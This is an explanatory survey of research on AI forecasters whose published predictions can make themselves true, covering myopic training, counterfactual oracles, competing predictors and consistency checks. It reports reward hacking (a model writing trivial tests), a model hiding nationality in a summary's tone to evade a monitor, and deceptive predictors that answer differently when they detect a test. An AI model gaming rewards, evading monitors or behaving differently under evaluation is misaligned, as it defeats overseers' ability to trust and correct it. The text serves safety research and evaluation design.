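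An unlikely prompt can also raise the probability a predictor assigns to being in a simulation. A prompt might include a lucky result from a truly random number generator, which is unlikely in the real world but easy for a simulation's operators to arrange. Developers can use more ordinary prompts, but this gives them less control over the world the model predicts. No prompt can rule out a simulation, because the same text could appear inside one. Training on old text can lower the probability the model assigns to a hidden hostile AI, but Hubinger and colleagues know of no similar way to lower its starting estimate that it is in a simulation.

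### A fixed source or every possible source

Hubinger and colleagues think the best protection is a predictor with a fixed, physical picture of its data source. It might predict, for example, whatever appears on a certain set of websites between 2015 and 2022. It can be uncertain about details, such as which pages the crawler missed, but it considers only ways of collecting data that physically exist. A simulated copy of those websites is a different source, so the model has no reason to predict what the copy would show. The same picture helps with prompts, because the model can recognize that a newspaper wrote the text and still predict what the real websites would show if the text appeared there.

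The alternative is a predictor that assigns weight to every process that could have produced its data, with more weight on those that have predicted the data well. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, does this for all computable processes. But a perfect simulation of the internet would have produced the same training data as the real internet, so the data is no evidence against the simulation. Only the model's starting assumptions can make the simulation seem unlikely.

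It is unclear which kind of predictor training will produce. Considering simulations does not improve a model's score in training, so it may never learn to. But if it learns a very general way of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this general search is the simplest solution, because a model with a fixed picture also has to store which sources count. They warn that one of the simplest ways to exclude simulated sources is to become a deceptive model, which works out which predictions will gain it the most power.

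A predictor could also consider simulations but refuse to let them influence it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They think this would probably require training something more like an agent, which people use predictors to avoid. To be confident that a model has a fixed picture of its data source, developers would probably have to examine how it represents that source internally.

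They also advise making data collection as simple as possible, so that the model can more easily learn an accurate picture of it. This conflicts with several other safeguards, because word lists, AI-text detectors and date limits each add a step between the world and the training data, and the model has to represent that step correctly.

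## Myopic training and unread predictions

A predictive model can have information about which system it is, today's date and the fact that a newspaper will print its answer, and still give the forecast it would have given without this information. Whether it does so depends partly on what its training rewarded. Some safeguards therefore leave this information in place and try to ensure that the model never gets a better training score by changing the world, so that training gives it no incentive to learn how.

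Unlike a filter or a disguise, this kind of safeguard can still work after the model infers a missing fact. But it works only through training, and a model may still develop aims that its training never rewarded.

### Scoring each answer alone

Suppose a model gives a series of answers and gets a score r for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the answer at step t that maximises the expected value of

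rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight of later scores. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only rₜ, the score for the current answer.

For example, a newspaper might ask the model whether the bank will fail this week and whether the stock market will rise next week. If the model gives the bank a 5.9% chance of failure, its expected loss on that answer is 0.22 nats. The market is then equally likely to rise or fall, which adds 0.69, for a total of about 0.9. If the model answers 20%, the real chance of failure is 14%, and its expected loss on the bank rises to 0.42. But if the 20% warning also leads the government to close the stock exchange next week, the model can be certain that the market won't rise, so its second loss is zero and its total is 0.42. Training on the total loss therefore favours the misleading 20%, while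 training on each answer's loss separately favours 5.9%.

Myopic training does not help the model choose between 5.9% and 94.1%, because each forecast affects the question it answers. Both have an expected loss of 0.22, and no later score is involved. Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that answers a single question, so the problems they found with scoring rules apply even to a perfectly myopic predictor. Their special scoring rules for questions with two outcomes keep the forecast close to a fixed point, but still give the predictor a reason to prefer the highest or lowest fixed point.

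Ordinary training on text is myopic in that a model's guess about one token cannot make later tokens easier to predict, since the text is already fixed. Hubinger and colleagues therefore assume that a pure predictor chooses each output as the best prediction, without trying to make later predictions easier. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many ways of training a predictor produce this myopia by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely.

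### Hidden incentives

Setting γ to zero does not guarantee a myopic model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of whether a learner would accept a worse score now to get easier data later. In the first, the learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best prediction for both was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step. In the second, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner played against its own previous move. Defecting earned an extra half point immediately but lost a full point at the next step, so a myopic learner should always defect.

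Simple learners passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate score, but the replacements favoured learners that had made their own data easier.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test even without selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it attributes the benefit of its previous move to its current one.

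As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if it gave up immediate reward, another learner received the later benefit. This largely solved the problem in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some settings. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate predictions but also changed users' interests faster.

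These were tiny models in artificial settings, but the selection effect does not depend on model size. A laboratory that releases several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record may select for influence over events, even if it trained each one myopically. Bengio and colleagues propose a training rule that forbids choosing between versions of a predictor based on their errors after release.

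Selection is one of four ways in which Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, expects predictors to start exploiting their influence without being trained to. A model may also search for the answer with the best expected score. A model trained on old data may generalise to exploiting its influence once its answers can affect the world. Finally, developers may build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment of a network's weights.

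### Reinforcement learning and longer horizons

Post-training can make a model less myopic. Developers who reward a whole answer train the model to choose early words partly for their effect on later ones. Rewarding a completed task, such as researching a bank and publishing a report on it, can also train the model to choose each step for its effect on later steps. A model trained on single answers may still ignore how an answer affects the next conversation. Bengio and colleagues object to reinforcement learning from human feedback because it rewards a model for how its answers affect the people who rate them.

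In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to keep reinforcement learning myopic. Their method rewards each step separately, but part of the reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer does the long-term planning, and the model gains nothing by setting up a later reward that the overseer hasn't foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward, including the overseer's approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

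Researchers compared myopic training with ordinary reinforcement learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The myopically trained model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

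In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while cash flow gave it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide it in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The myopically trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

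The hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on the result of the next step, even though a separate, frozen copy of the model took that step. They concluded that approval must not depend on the real consequences of an action. A forecaster's score normally does depend on them, because nobody can score a forecast of a bank failure until the bank has failed or survived, so developers cannot apply the method directly to published forecasts. The method also doesn't prevent a model from gaming a single step, which includes making a self-fulfilling forecast.

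The method also has a drawback, since a model will not learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for much more capable future systems, whose plans people might not be able to judge. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

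### Scoring only unread answers

A developer can remove a model's incentive to make its current answer come true by scoring that answer only if nobody reads it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls a model scored this way a counterfactual oracle.

After the oracle answers a question, a random device decides, with a small probability, to seal the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the sealed answer and gives the oracle its score. If the device doesn't seal the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The reward is

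R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the device seals the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only the sealed cases can affect the expected reward, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. The answer cannot affect F in those cases, which leaves nothing to gain by manipulating readers.

The right answer for the bank is 5%. The oracle has to answer before the device either seals the answer or doesn't, so it gives the same answer in both cases. If the 5% is printed, it is only slightly wrong.

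The error can be larger when publication has a stronger effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for giving it.

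This method is slow. If the device seals 1% of answers, the developer has to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, then wait for the predicted events to be resolved. The questions must also have answers that a machine can check. The developer can ask whether a medical treatment works only if people are willing to test the treatment even when they can't read the prediction.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer is sealed only in the world model that the oracle uses to choose it. People could then read every real answer. However, the developer must be able to specify that world model, which is much harder in a language model that learned its picture of the world from text.

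### How influence can return

When the device seals an oracle's answer, people will want to ask the question again. If the newspaper then asks a second oracle, the first may have predicted this. The correct sealed answer then depends on how customers react to the second oracle's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again. Rubi and Johannes point out that such a rule is hard to enforce, because people can rephrase a question or split it into parts.

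The same problem arises when two laboratories each have a counterfactual oracle. Suppose two newspapers use them to forecast the same bank failure, and customers react to whichever forecast they read. When the device seals the first forecast, the second newspaper will usually still print its own. If the first oracle predicts that the second will answer 80%, its own best answer is 86%. If the second predicts that the first will answer 86%, its best answer is 90%, and so on towards 94.1%. The two answers are correct given each other only if both are 5.9%, 50% or 94.1%. The answer of 5% is no longer among them, although each laboratory followed the procedure.

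The newspapers could share a random device that seals either both answers or neither, and score the oracles only when both are sealed. The right answer would again be 5%. This requires the competitors to cooperate, and it fails if a third newspaper publishes its own forecast.

Related models can also create a connection without access to each other's answers. Two copies of a model that get the same question will probably give similar answers. If one copy has information that people will read the other's answer, it may treat its own choice as evidence about that answer. Choosing 94.1% would then be evidence that the other copy will also give 94.1% and that the bank will fail, even if the device seals the first copy's answer. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that takes such connections into account "acausal", because its answer doesn't cause the other one. They consider it dangerous for the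 same reason as an oracle that uses its direct influence.

If customers are used to reading a forecast every morning, sealing one may frighten them. Suppose this raises the bank's chance of failure from 5% to 15%. The correct sealed answer is then 15%, and printing it raises the real chance to about 10%, compared with 5.7% for a printed 5%. The newspaper can reduce this effect by regularly leaving out forecasts for unimportant reasons, so that customers can't infer anything about the bank from a missing one.

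If the device seals only one answer in a million, a model may assign a higher probability to an answer going unread because of a broken website or an attack on the newspaper than because of sealing. It could then predict the consequences of the attack. Sealing more answers makes sealing a more likely explanation, but leaves readers with fewer forecasts.

### Ignoring consequences

Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it chooses its answer without considering any connection between that answer and the world. They say such a predictor follows a "lonely" causal decision theory, because it ignores what its answer reveals about other models and treats people's behaviour as fixed. The bank question has only one correct answer for such a predictor.

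A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, but it may still choose words to influence the people who do. It is therefore not necessarily consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare it to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that will impress real friends. Scoring only answers that nobody reads removes the reward for influencing readers, but it doesn't show what the model will do if it has acquired other aims.

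A predictor that ignores the consequences of its predictions can also be wrong about the world without being dangerous. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the predictor answer as if a much simpler oracle will answer in its place. If the simple oracle always gives a 10% chance that the bank will fail, the predictor calculates that the bank would then fail with probability 7.5% and gives that answer. This stops the chain of predictions about predictions before it reaches a fixed point. But they know of no training method that reliably makes a predictor ignore its consequences, and training on old data does not settle whether it will.

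Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme has the slightly different aim of increasing a model's intelligence while limiting its goals and its ability to act. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Scientist AI*, where they describe agency as a combination of the three. Bengio and colleagues use the term "consequence invariance" for their rule that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers.

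The programme also depends on how the developers represent text. If a bank's director writes that the bank is sound, the training data record that the director wrote this. The model has to estimate separately how probable it is that the bank is sound. Bengio and colleagues intend this to reward the model for explaining why people make claims instead of imitating those claims.

The separate code that decides which answers to release has a guardrail that compares the estimated risk of harm from publishing with the risk from not publishing. It measures each risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If nobody publishes a forecast, the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Publishing a forecast of 5.9% raises the log-odds of failure by about 0.18, while publishing one of 94.1% raises them by about 5.7. A limit of 1 on the increase would allow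 the first forecast and block the second. The guardrail works only if the predictor estimates the harm accurately.

The proof that dangerous predictors should be rare applies to the predictor together with this guardrail. It has the form

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training increases that share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at every level, and training makes them at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but they have not measured them for a real system.

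The argument is strongest for harms that require many coordinated wrong answers, because a predictor is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. A single bad forecast can cause a bank run, so preventing one depends heavily on the guardrail. The proof also covers only a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several predictors to future work, and such interactions can lead two counterfactual oracles back to a fixed point.

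Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the same methods could turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. According to the interviewer, Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

### Competing predictors

People often ask for a forecast to help them decide what to do. They can ask what would happen under each option, which removes the forecast's direct effect on the outcome. But the predictor can still influence which option they choose.

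Suppose a regulator has two plans for rescuing a failing bank. The bank would survive with probability 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. The regulator asks a predictor about both plans, chooses the one with the higher forecast chance of survival, and scores the forecast for that plan with the log score. If the predictor gives the true probabilities, the regulator chooses plan A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it instead forecasts 20% for plan A, the regulator chooses plan B, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The score is higher because the outcome is easier to predict under plan B, even though the bank is more likely to fail.

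Hudson takes these probabilities from work by Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that when a single predictor advises someone who always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the person chooses the best option. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, used a model that includes audits to find a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a simpler setting. Hudson instead adds a competing predictor.

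With two predictors, each one's score is its log score minus the other's. The regulator considers the more favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the best plan. If both predictors are honest, the regulator chooses plan A and both expect a score of zero. If one says 20% for plan A and the other honestly says 50%, the regulator still chooses plan A, and the dishonest predictor expects to lose 0.22. If both say 20%, the regulator chooses plan B and both expect zero, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest answer. Moving the regulator to an easier question no longer helps, because it raises both log scores equally and the gains cancel out.

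Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing only its own answers, the regulator chooses the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this result, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the right incentive by accident. The predictors have less reason to be accurate about options the regulator rejects. If the regulator sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options, the predictors have to be honest about all of them.

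A newspaper could use this method by treating each number it might print as a separate option. It would ask both predictors how likely the bank is to fail after a forecast of 5.9%, and after one of 94.1%, then print the forecast that makes failure less likely. Neither predictor would gain by steering the newspaper towards a more predictable collapse.

The options have to be specific, because a predictor can influence choices they leave open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes. The predictor could influence the choice of dish by forecasting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which might lead the diner to order something cheap. Describing every detail creates a huge number of options, but the diner can narrow them down by repeatedly comparing one half with the other. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

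Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training some predictors to exploit their influence. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decisions stopped improving early. Overall accuracy and the decisions both kept improving when predictors competed. A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a predictor removed more of the manipulation than taking away the reward for it did.

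The main proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. In the simulation, the method also worked when the two predictors disagreed slightly, but nobody has shown that it works for large models with very different information. The method needs a decision-maker who follows the agreed rule. If the regulator ignores one forecast because it looks implausible, a predictor may again be able to influence the choice.

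### Harm without self-location

Published forecasts can lead to a bad fixed point even if the predictor has no information about itself and no goal of influencing anyone. Suppose a newspaper prints a yearly forecast of the probability that each of many similar banks will fail. The predictor could be a single number in a spreadsheet, used for every bank and replaced each year by the share of banks that failed.

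If the customers react as before, the forecast changes each year according to

next forecast = f(current forecast).

A forecast of 60% causes about 63% of the banks to fail. The newspaper then prints 63%, and about 68% fail. If the first forecast had been 40%, later forecasts would have fallen instead.

| Retraining rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
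| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 79% | 21% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% |
| 8 | 93% | 7% |
| Eventually | 94.1% | 5.9% |

Each update fits the predictor to the latest data. The update is perfectly myopic because it doesn't account for the new forecast's effect on the next year's data. The newspaper would see the predictor's errors shrink in the later rounds and might conclude that the model had learned more about banks.

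Research on performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict, explains when repeated retraining converges. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model "stable" if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. For the bank, the stable forecasts are the three fixed points. The paper proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data do not react too strongly to the model's predictions.

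*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as

ε < α/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, α how sharply the loss curves upwards, and β how quickly its slope can change. For squared error, α/β is 1. The condition then requires that raising the forecast by one percentage point always changes the real chance by less than one point. Near a 50% forecast, the bank's customers change it by 1.35 points, so the guarantee does not apply. Small errors grow there, which is why retraining moves away from 50%. Near 5.9% and 94.1%, the change is only 0.3 points, so errors shrink quickly.

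A weaker reaction would make the bank safe from this process. If panic could raise the chance of failure by at most 60 percentage points instead of 90, the largest change would be 0.9 points. Retraining would then bring every starting forecast down to about 5.5%.

Retraining may also never settle on a stable prediction. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get extra care, and retraining on the results lowers the prediction to 20%. They then lose the extra care, and their risk returns to 90%. A predictor that optimised its score would do more harm than one that kept switching, because it would predict exactly 70% and these patients would never get extra care. Their real risk would be 90%, so the forecast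 would be off by 20 points, whereas any forecast above 70% would bring the risk down to 20% and be off by more than 50 points.

A developer can't assume that a predictor is accurate just because retraining no longer changes it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining reaches the only stable model, but that model has the highest loss of all possible models once its effects on what it predicts are counted.

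Oesterheld and colleagues see one advantage in using retraining rather than a predictor that optimises its influence. The fixed point that retraining reaches depends on where it started, not on any goal the predictor has. In their own version of the bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 65% leads to 90%. This makes deliberate manipulation less likely, but customers still lose their savings if the newspaper happens to start too high.

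Maxwell described a similar process in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. People ask a predictor the same question repeatedly, and each time it learns how they reacted to its last answer. The answers keep changing until one comes true. The same can happen with two predictors that have no knowledge of themselves, if each learns the other's forecast. Maxwell adds that a capable predictor might foresee the whole process and give the final answer immediately. A newspaper would then lose the warning that slowly rising forecasts could have given it.

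Maxwell suggests asking for a prediction on the condition that people ignore it and take no action. The newspaper can train for this by keeping its forecasts for some banks sealed each year and retraining only on those banks. Their observed failure rate stays at 5%, whatever the newspaper prints about the others, as long as panic about one bank does not spread to the banks with no published forecast.

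The newspaper can also record each published forecast next to the outcome, so that the predictor can learn how customers react. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to use outcomes observed after release in a later training run. But a newspaper whose first forecast was 60% would have data only for forecasts of 60% and above. The predictor could learn that higher forecasts lead to more failures without discovering that a forecast of 5.9% would also have come true.

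## Consistency checks

A newspaper may not be able to tell from a single forecast whether its predictive model has located itself, but it can ask several related questions and compare the answers. This can expose answers that don't fit together, or that change when the model has more reason to expect a reader. It doesn't stop the model from recognising that people will read its forecast.

The simplest check is to compare logically related forecasts, such as the chance that a bank will fail and the chance that it will survive. A tester can also repeat a question with a different date, author or other cue. In the most direct check, the tester asks the same question twice, saying once that people will act on the answer and once that they will ignore it.

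### How a check works

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method for testing models whose answers nobody can verify. The tester writes a group of questions whose true answers must obey a known rule, asks each one in a separate conversation, and checks whether the answers break the rule. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

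If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, a simple measure of inconsistency is

|p + q − 1|.

Answers of 40% and 70% score 0.1. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should also repeat questions and look for violations larger than this ordinary variation.

The simple measure gives the same score to answers of 50% and 60% as to answers of 89% and 1%, although the second pair is arguably worse. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead calculate the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. For an event and its opposite, this is

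−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The first pair now scores 0.01 and the second 0.057. Consistent answers score zero on both measures.

### Early results

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which cannot change who is winning. The program's evaluations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), differed between equivalent positions by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Even a superhuman program can therefore make mistakes that a beginner can recognise, though a tester may have to search hard for them.

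They also gave 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals and records move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
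| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of these violations. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate dropped to 2.9% on the first rule but rose to 17.3% on reworded questions.

Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten rules, with 500 groups of questions for each. For 58% of the event-and-opposite pairs taken from forecasting sites, the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, were at least as inconsistent as giving the event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The more consistent models were usually more accurate. The correlation was strongest for a rule about conditional probabilities, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Consistency on other rules had little correlation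 with accuracy.

### Results on newer models

Newer models are much more consistent when they can see the related questions together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models gave very consistent probabilities to the listed outcomes of a single event. Models still give inconsistent answers when the questions are asked separately. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and a higher chance that it would control at least 75%.

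Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared asking related questions in separate prompts with asking them all in one. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock on 100 occasions and asked for the chances of 14 related price movements the next day. They measured inconsistency as the smallest number of percentage points such that moving each forecast by no more than that amount could make all 14 consistent. With separate prompts, it averaged about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Using one prompt is a good way to get coherent forecasts but a poor way to test a model, because the model can see which answers have to agree.

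Harder questions separate the newest models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them about events that depend on something they had to infer. In one item, a model reads newspapers' reports on whether a textile plant will close, together with the newspapers' past accuracy. The correct chance that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The plant will close with probability 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

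0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and compared the model's overall answer with the one its other answers implied. The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. But all seven models almost always gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so checking the total is no longer much of a test of consistency.

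In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so these checks can identify unreliable answers before anyone knows the outcome. The checks are also relevant to Bengio and colleagues' predictor, whose training is meant to make such answers agree.

### Coherent forecasts that cause harm

A predictor that has started a bank run can pass a coherence test. In the bank example, a printed forecast of a 94.1% chance of failure makes itself true. If the newspaper then asks how likely the bank is to survive, the correct answer is 5.9%. The two answers add up to 100%, and both measures of inconsistency are zero. More rules would not help, because a coherence test checks only whether the forecasts could all describe one possible world, and a world in which the forecast has caused a panic is possible.

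Comparing forecasts with outcomes does not solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts which influence events can be correct on average within each of many overlapping groups, a strict standard called multicalibration, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a newspaper could print a 94.1% chance of failure for each of 1,000 similar banks. About 941 would fail, and the share would be roughly right among large banks, small banks and banks in every region, but the forecasts would give no clue to which banks would survive.

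A coherence test can also flag forecasts that would each be correct if the newspaper printed only that one. If one copy of the predictor forecasts the chance of failure and another forecasts the chance of survival, each may answer as if the newspaper will print its own forecast. Both could then answer 94.1%, which adds up to 188%. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not suited to predictions that influence events, because it queries separate copies of a model and does not account for several fixed points.

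### Changing dates, authors and cues

The tester can ask the same question in different contexts. The newspaper might request a forecast under an analyst's name and then under an AI model's name, or with and without a list of tools. If the answer jumps from 5% to 94% when the heading names an AI, the reason is still uncertain. A predictor is supposed to use the heading as evidence, since an AI forecaster may write a different report from an analyst. A new date can also change the answer for ordinary reasons, such as higher interest rates.

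Irrelevant details also affect models' forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee or felt optimistic. Most notes made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and the worst increased their inconsistency about tenfold. A tester therefore needs a placebo, such as the note about coffee, and should look for cues that change the forecast more than the placebo does.

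An unchanged forecast is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the new cue. To study this, Hubinger and colleagues suggest taking a passage that the model probably saw in training, such as part of a textbook on electromagnetism, and changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven. The model might continue with the original textbook, write science fiction or work out the physics of seven dimensions. A model that returns to the original text may also ignore a false date, in which case the date check reveals little about how it uses real dates.

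### Telling the model whether people will act

Hubinger and colleagues include the read-versus-ignored test in a list of possible signs that a model is acting as an agent, but they report no results from it. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that exploits its influence may choose a simple experiment because the result is easier to predict. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model prefers simple experiments only in the first version, it is probably taking its influence into account.

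When the answer is a probability, the tester can measure the difference between the two versions in log-odds, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does. The table shows four possible results for the bank.

| Told that customers will read it | Told that nobody will read it | Change in log-odds | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | The model disregards its influence |
| 5.9% | 5% | 0.18 | It expects a small effect |
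| 94.1% | 5% | 5.7 | It expects its forecast to start a run |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 | It disbelieves the second statement, or is wrong about the bank |

In the third row, the model's answer depends strongly on whether it will be read. Publication changes the outcome, so this difference does not prove that the model was optimising for the bank to fail, or even that it made a mistake. Requiring the same answer in both versions would penalise a predictor for describing this effect correctly.

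The newspaper can also ask what will happen if it prints a particular number, as in Hudson's method. A good predictor's answers would show that a forecast of 5.9% would also have come true. If the predictor still answers 94.1% when the choice is left open, the newspaper has a good reason not to print that number.

To answer these follow-up questions, the predictor must distinguish what a printed forecast causes from what it indicates. If newspapers print high forecasts mainly about weak banks, many of those banks would have failed anyway. Potash tested a similar distinction using tables of battery data, where technicians had used slow charging mostly on the better batteries. The models usually estimated the effect of the charging method correctly. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one clear mistake, giving the rate among batteries charged a certain way instead of the effect of charging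 them that way.

### When the model recognises the check

It is hard to make the statement that people will ignore an answer both true and believable, because somebody has to compare the two answers and a capable model can infer this. The newspaper could have a program compare them and reveal only whether the change exceeded a limit. It could also choose at random which answers to seal, as with a counterfactual oracle, so that the statement is at least true of the customers. A model that has learned about the procedure may still give 5% both times during tests and 94.1% when it expects its answer to be published.

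Testers can ask the paired questions weeks apart and word them differently, but rewording adds noise. In Potash's tests, the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other forecasts typically varied by 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds from one wording to another. If the read-versus-ignored test is about as noisy, a change of 5.7 would be obvious, but one of 0.18 would be hard to detect. With a typical variation of 0.5, testers would need about 31 pairs for a change of 0.18 to reach two standard errors.

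Training can also make a model pass consistency checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several experiments in which further training made language models' probabilities more coherent. Such training may make the forecasts more useful, but it also makes passing the checks weaker evidence about how the model reasons. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules but did not reliably become more consistent with others or more accurate.

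Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search for news, and trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This reduced consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Forecasts can therefore be perfectly consistent but less accurate, even when nobody is trying to deceive the tester.

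Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI invent checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. This makes it harder for the forecaster to prepare, since there is no fixed list of checks, but it may still detect that it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues advise against training a model on their questions, since it could learn the desired answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They also warn that a deceptive model could imitate any behaviour that a test rewards. Testers can therefore use these checks to look for early warning signs, but not to rule out deception.

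### Comparing runs and models

Repeating the same question can reveal that a predictor's answers are split between fixed points, so the spread of the answers is more informative than their average. If five runs give 5.9% and five give 94.1%, the newspaper should investigate before printing anything. It should not print the average of 50%, which is also a fixed point in the bank example. Printing it would make the bank ten times as likely to fail as it would be without a forecast.

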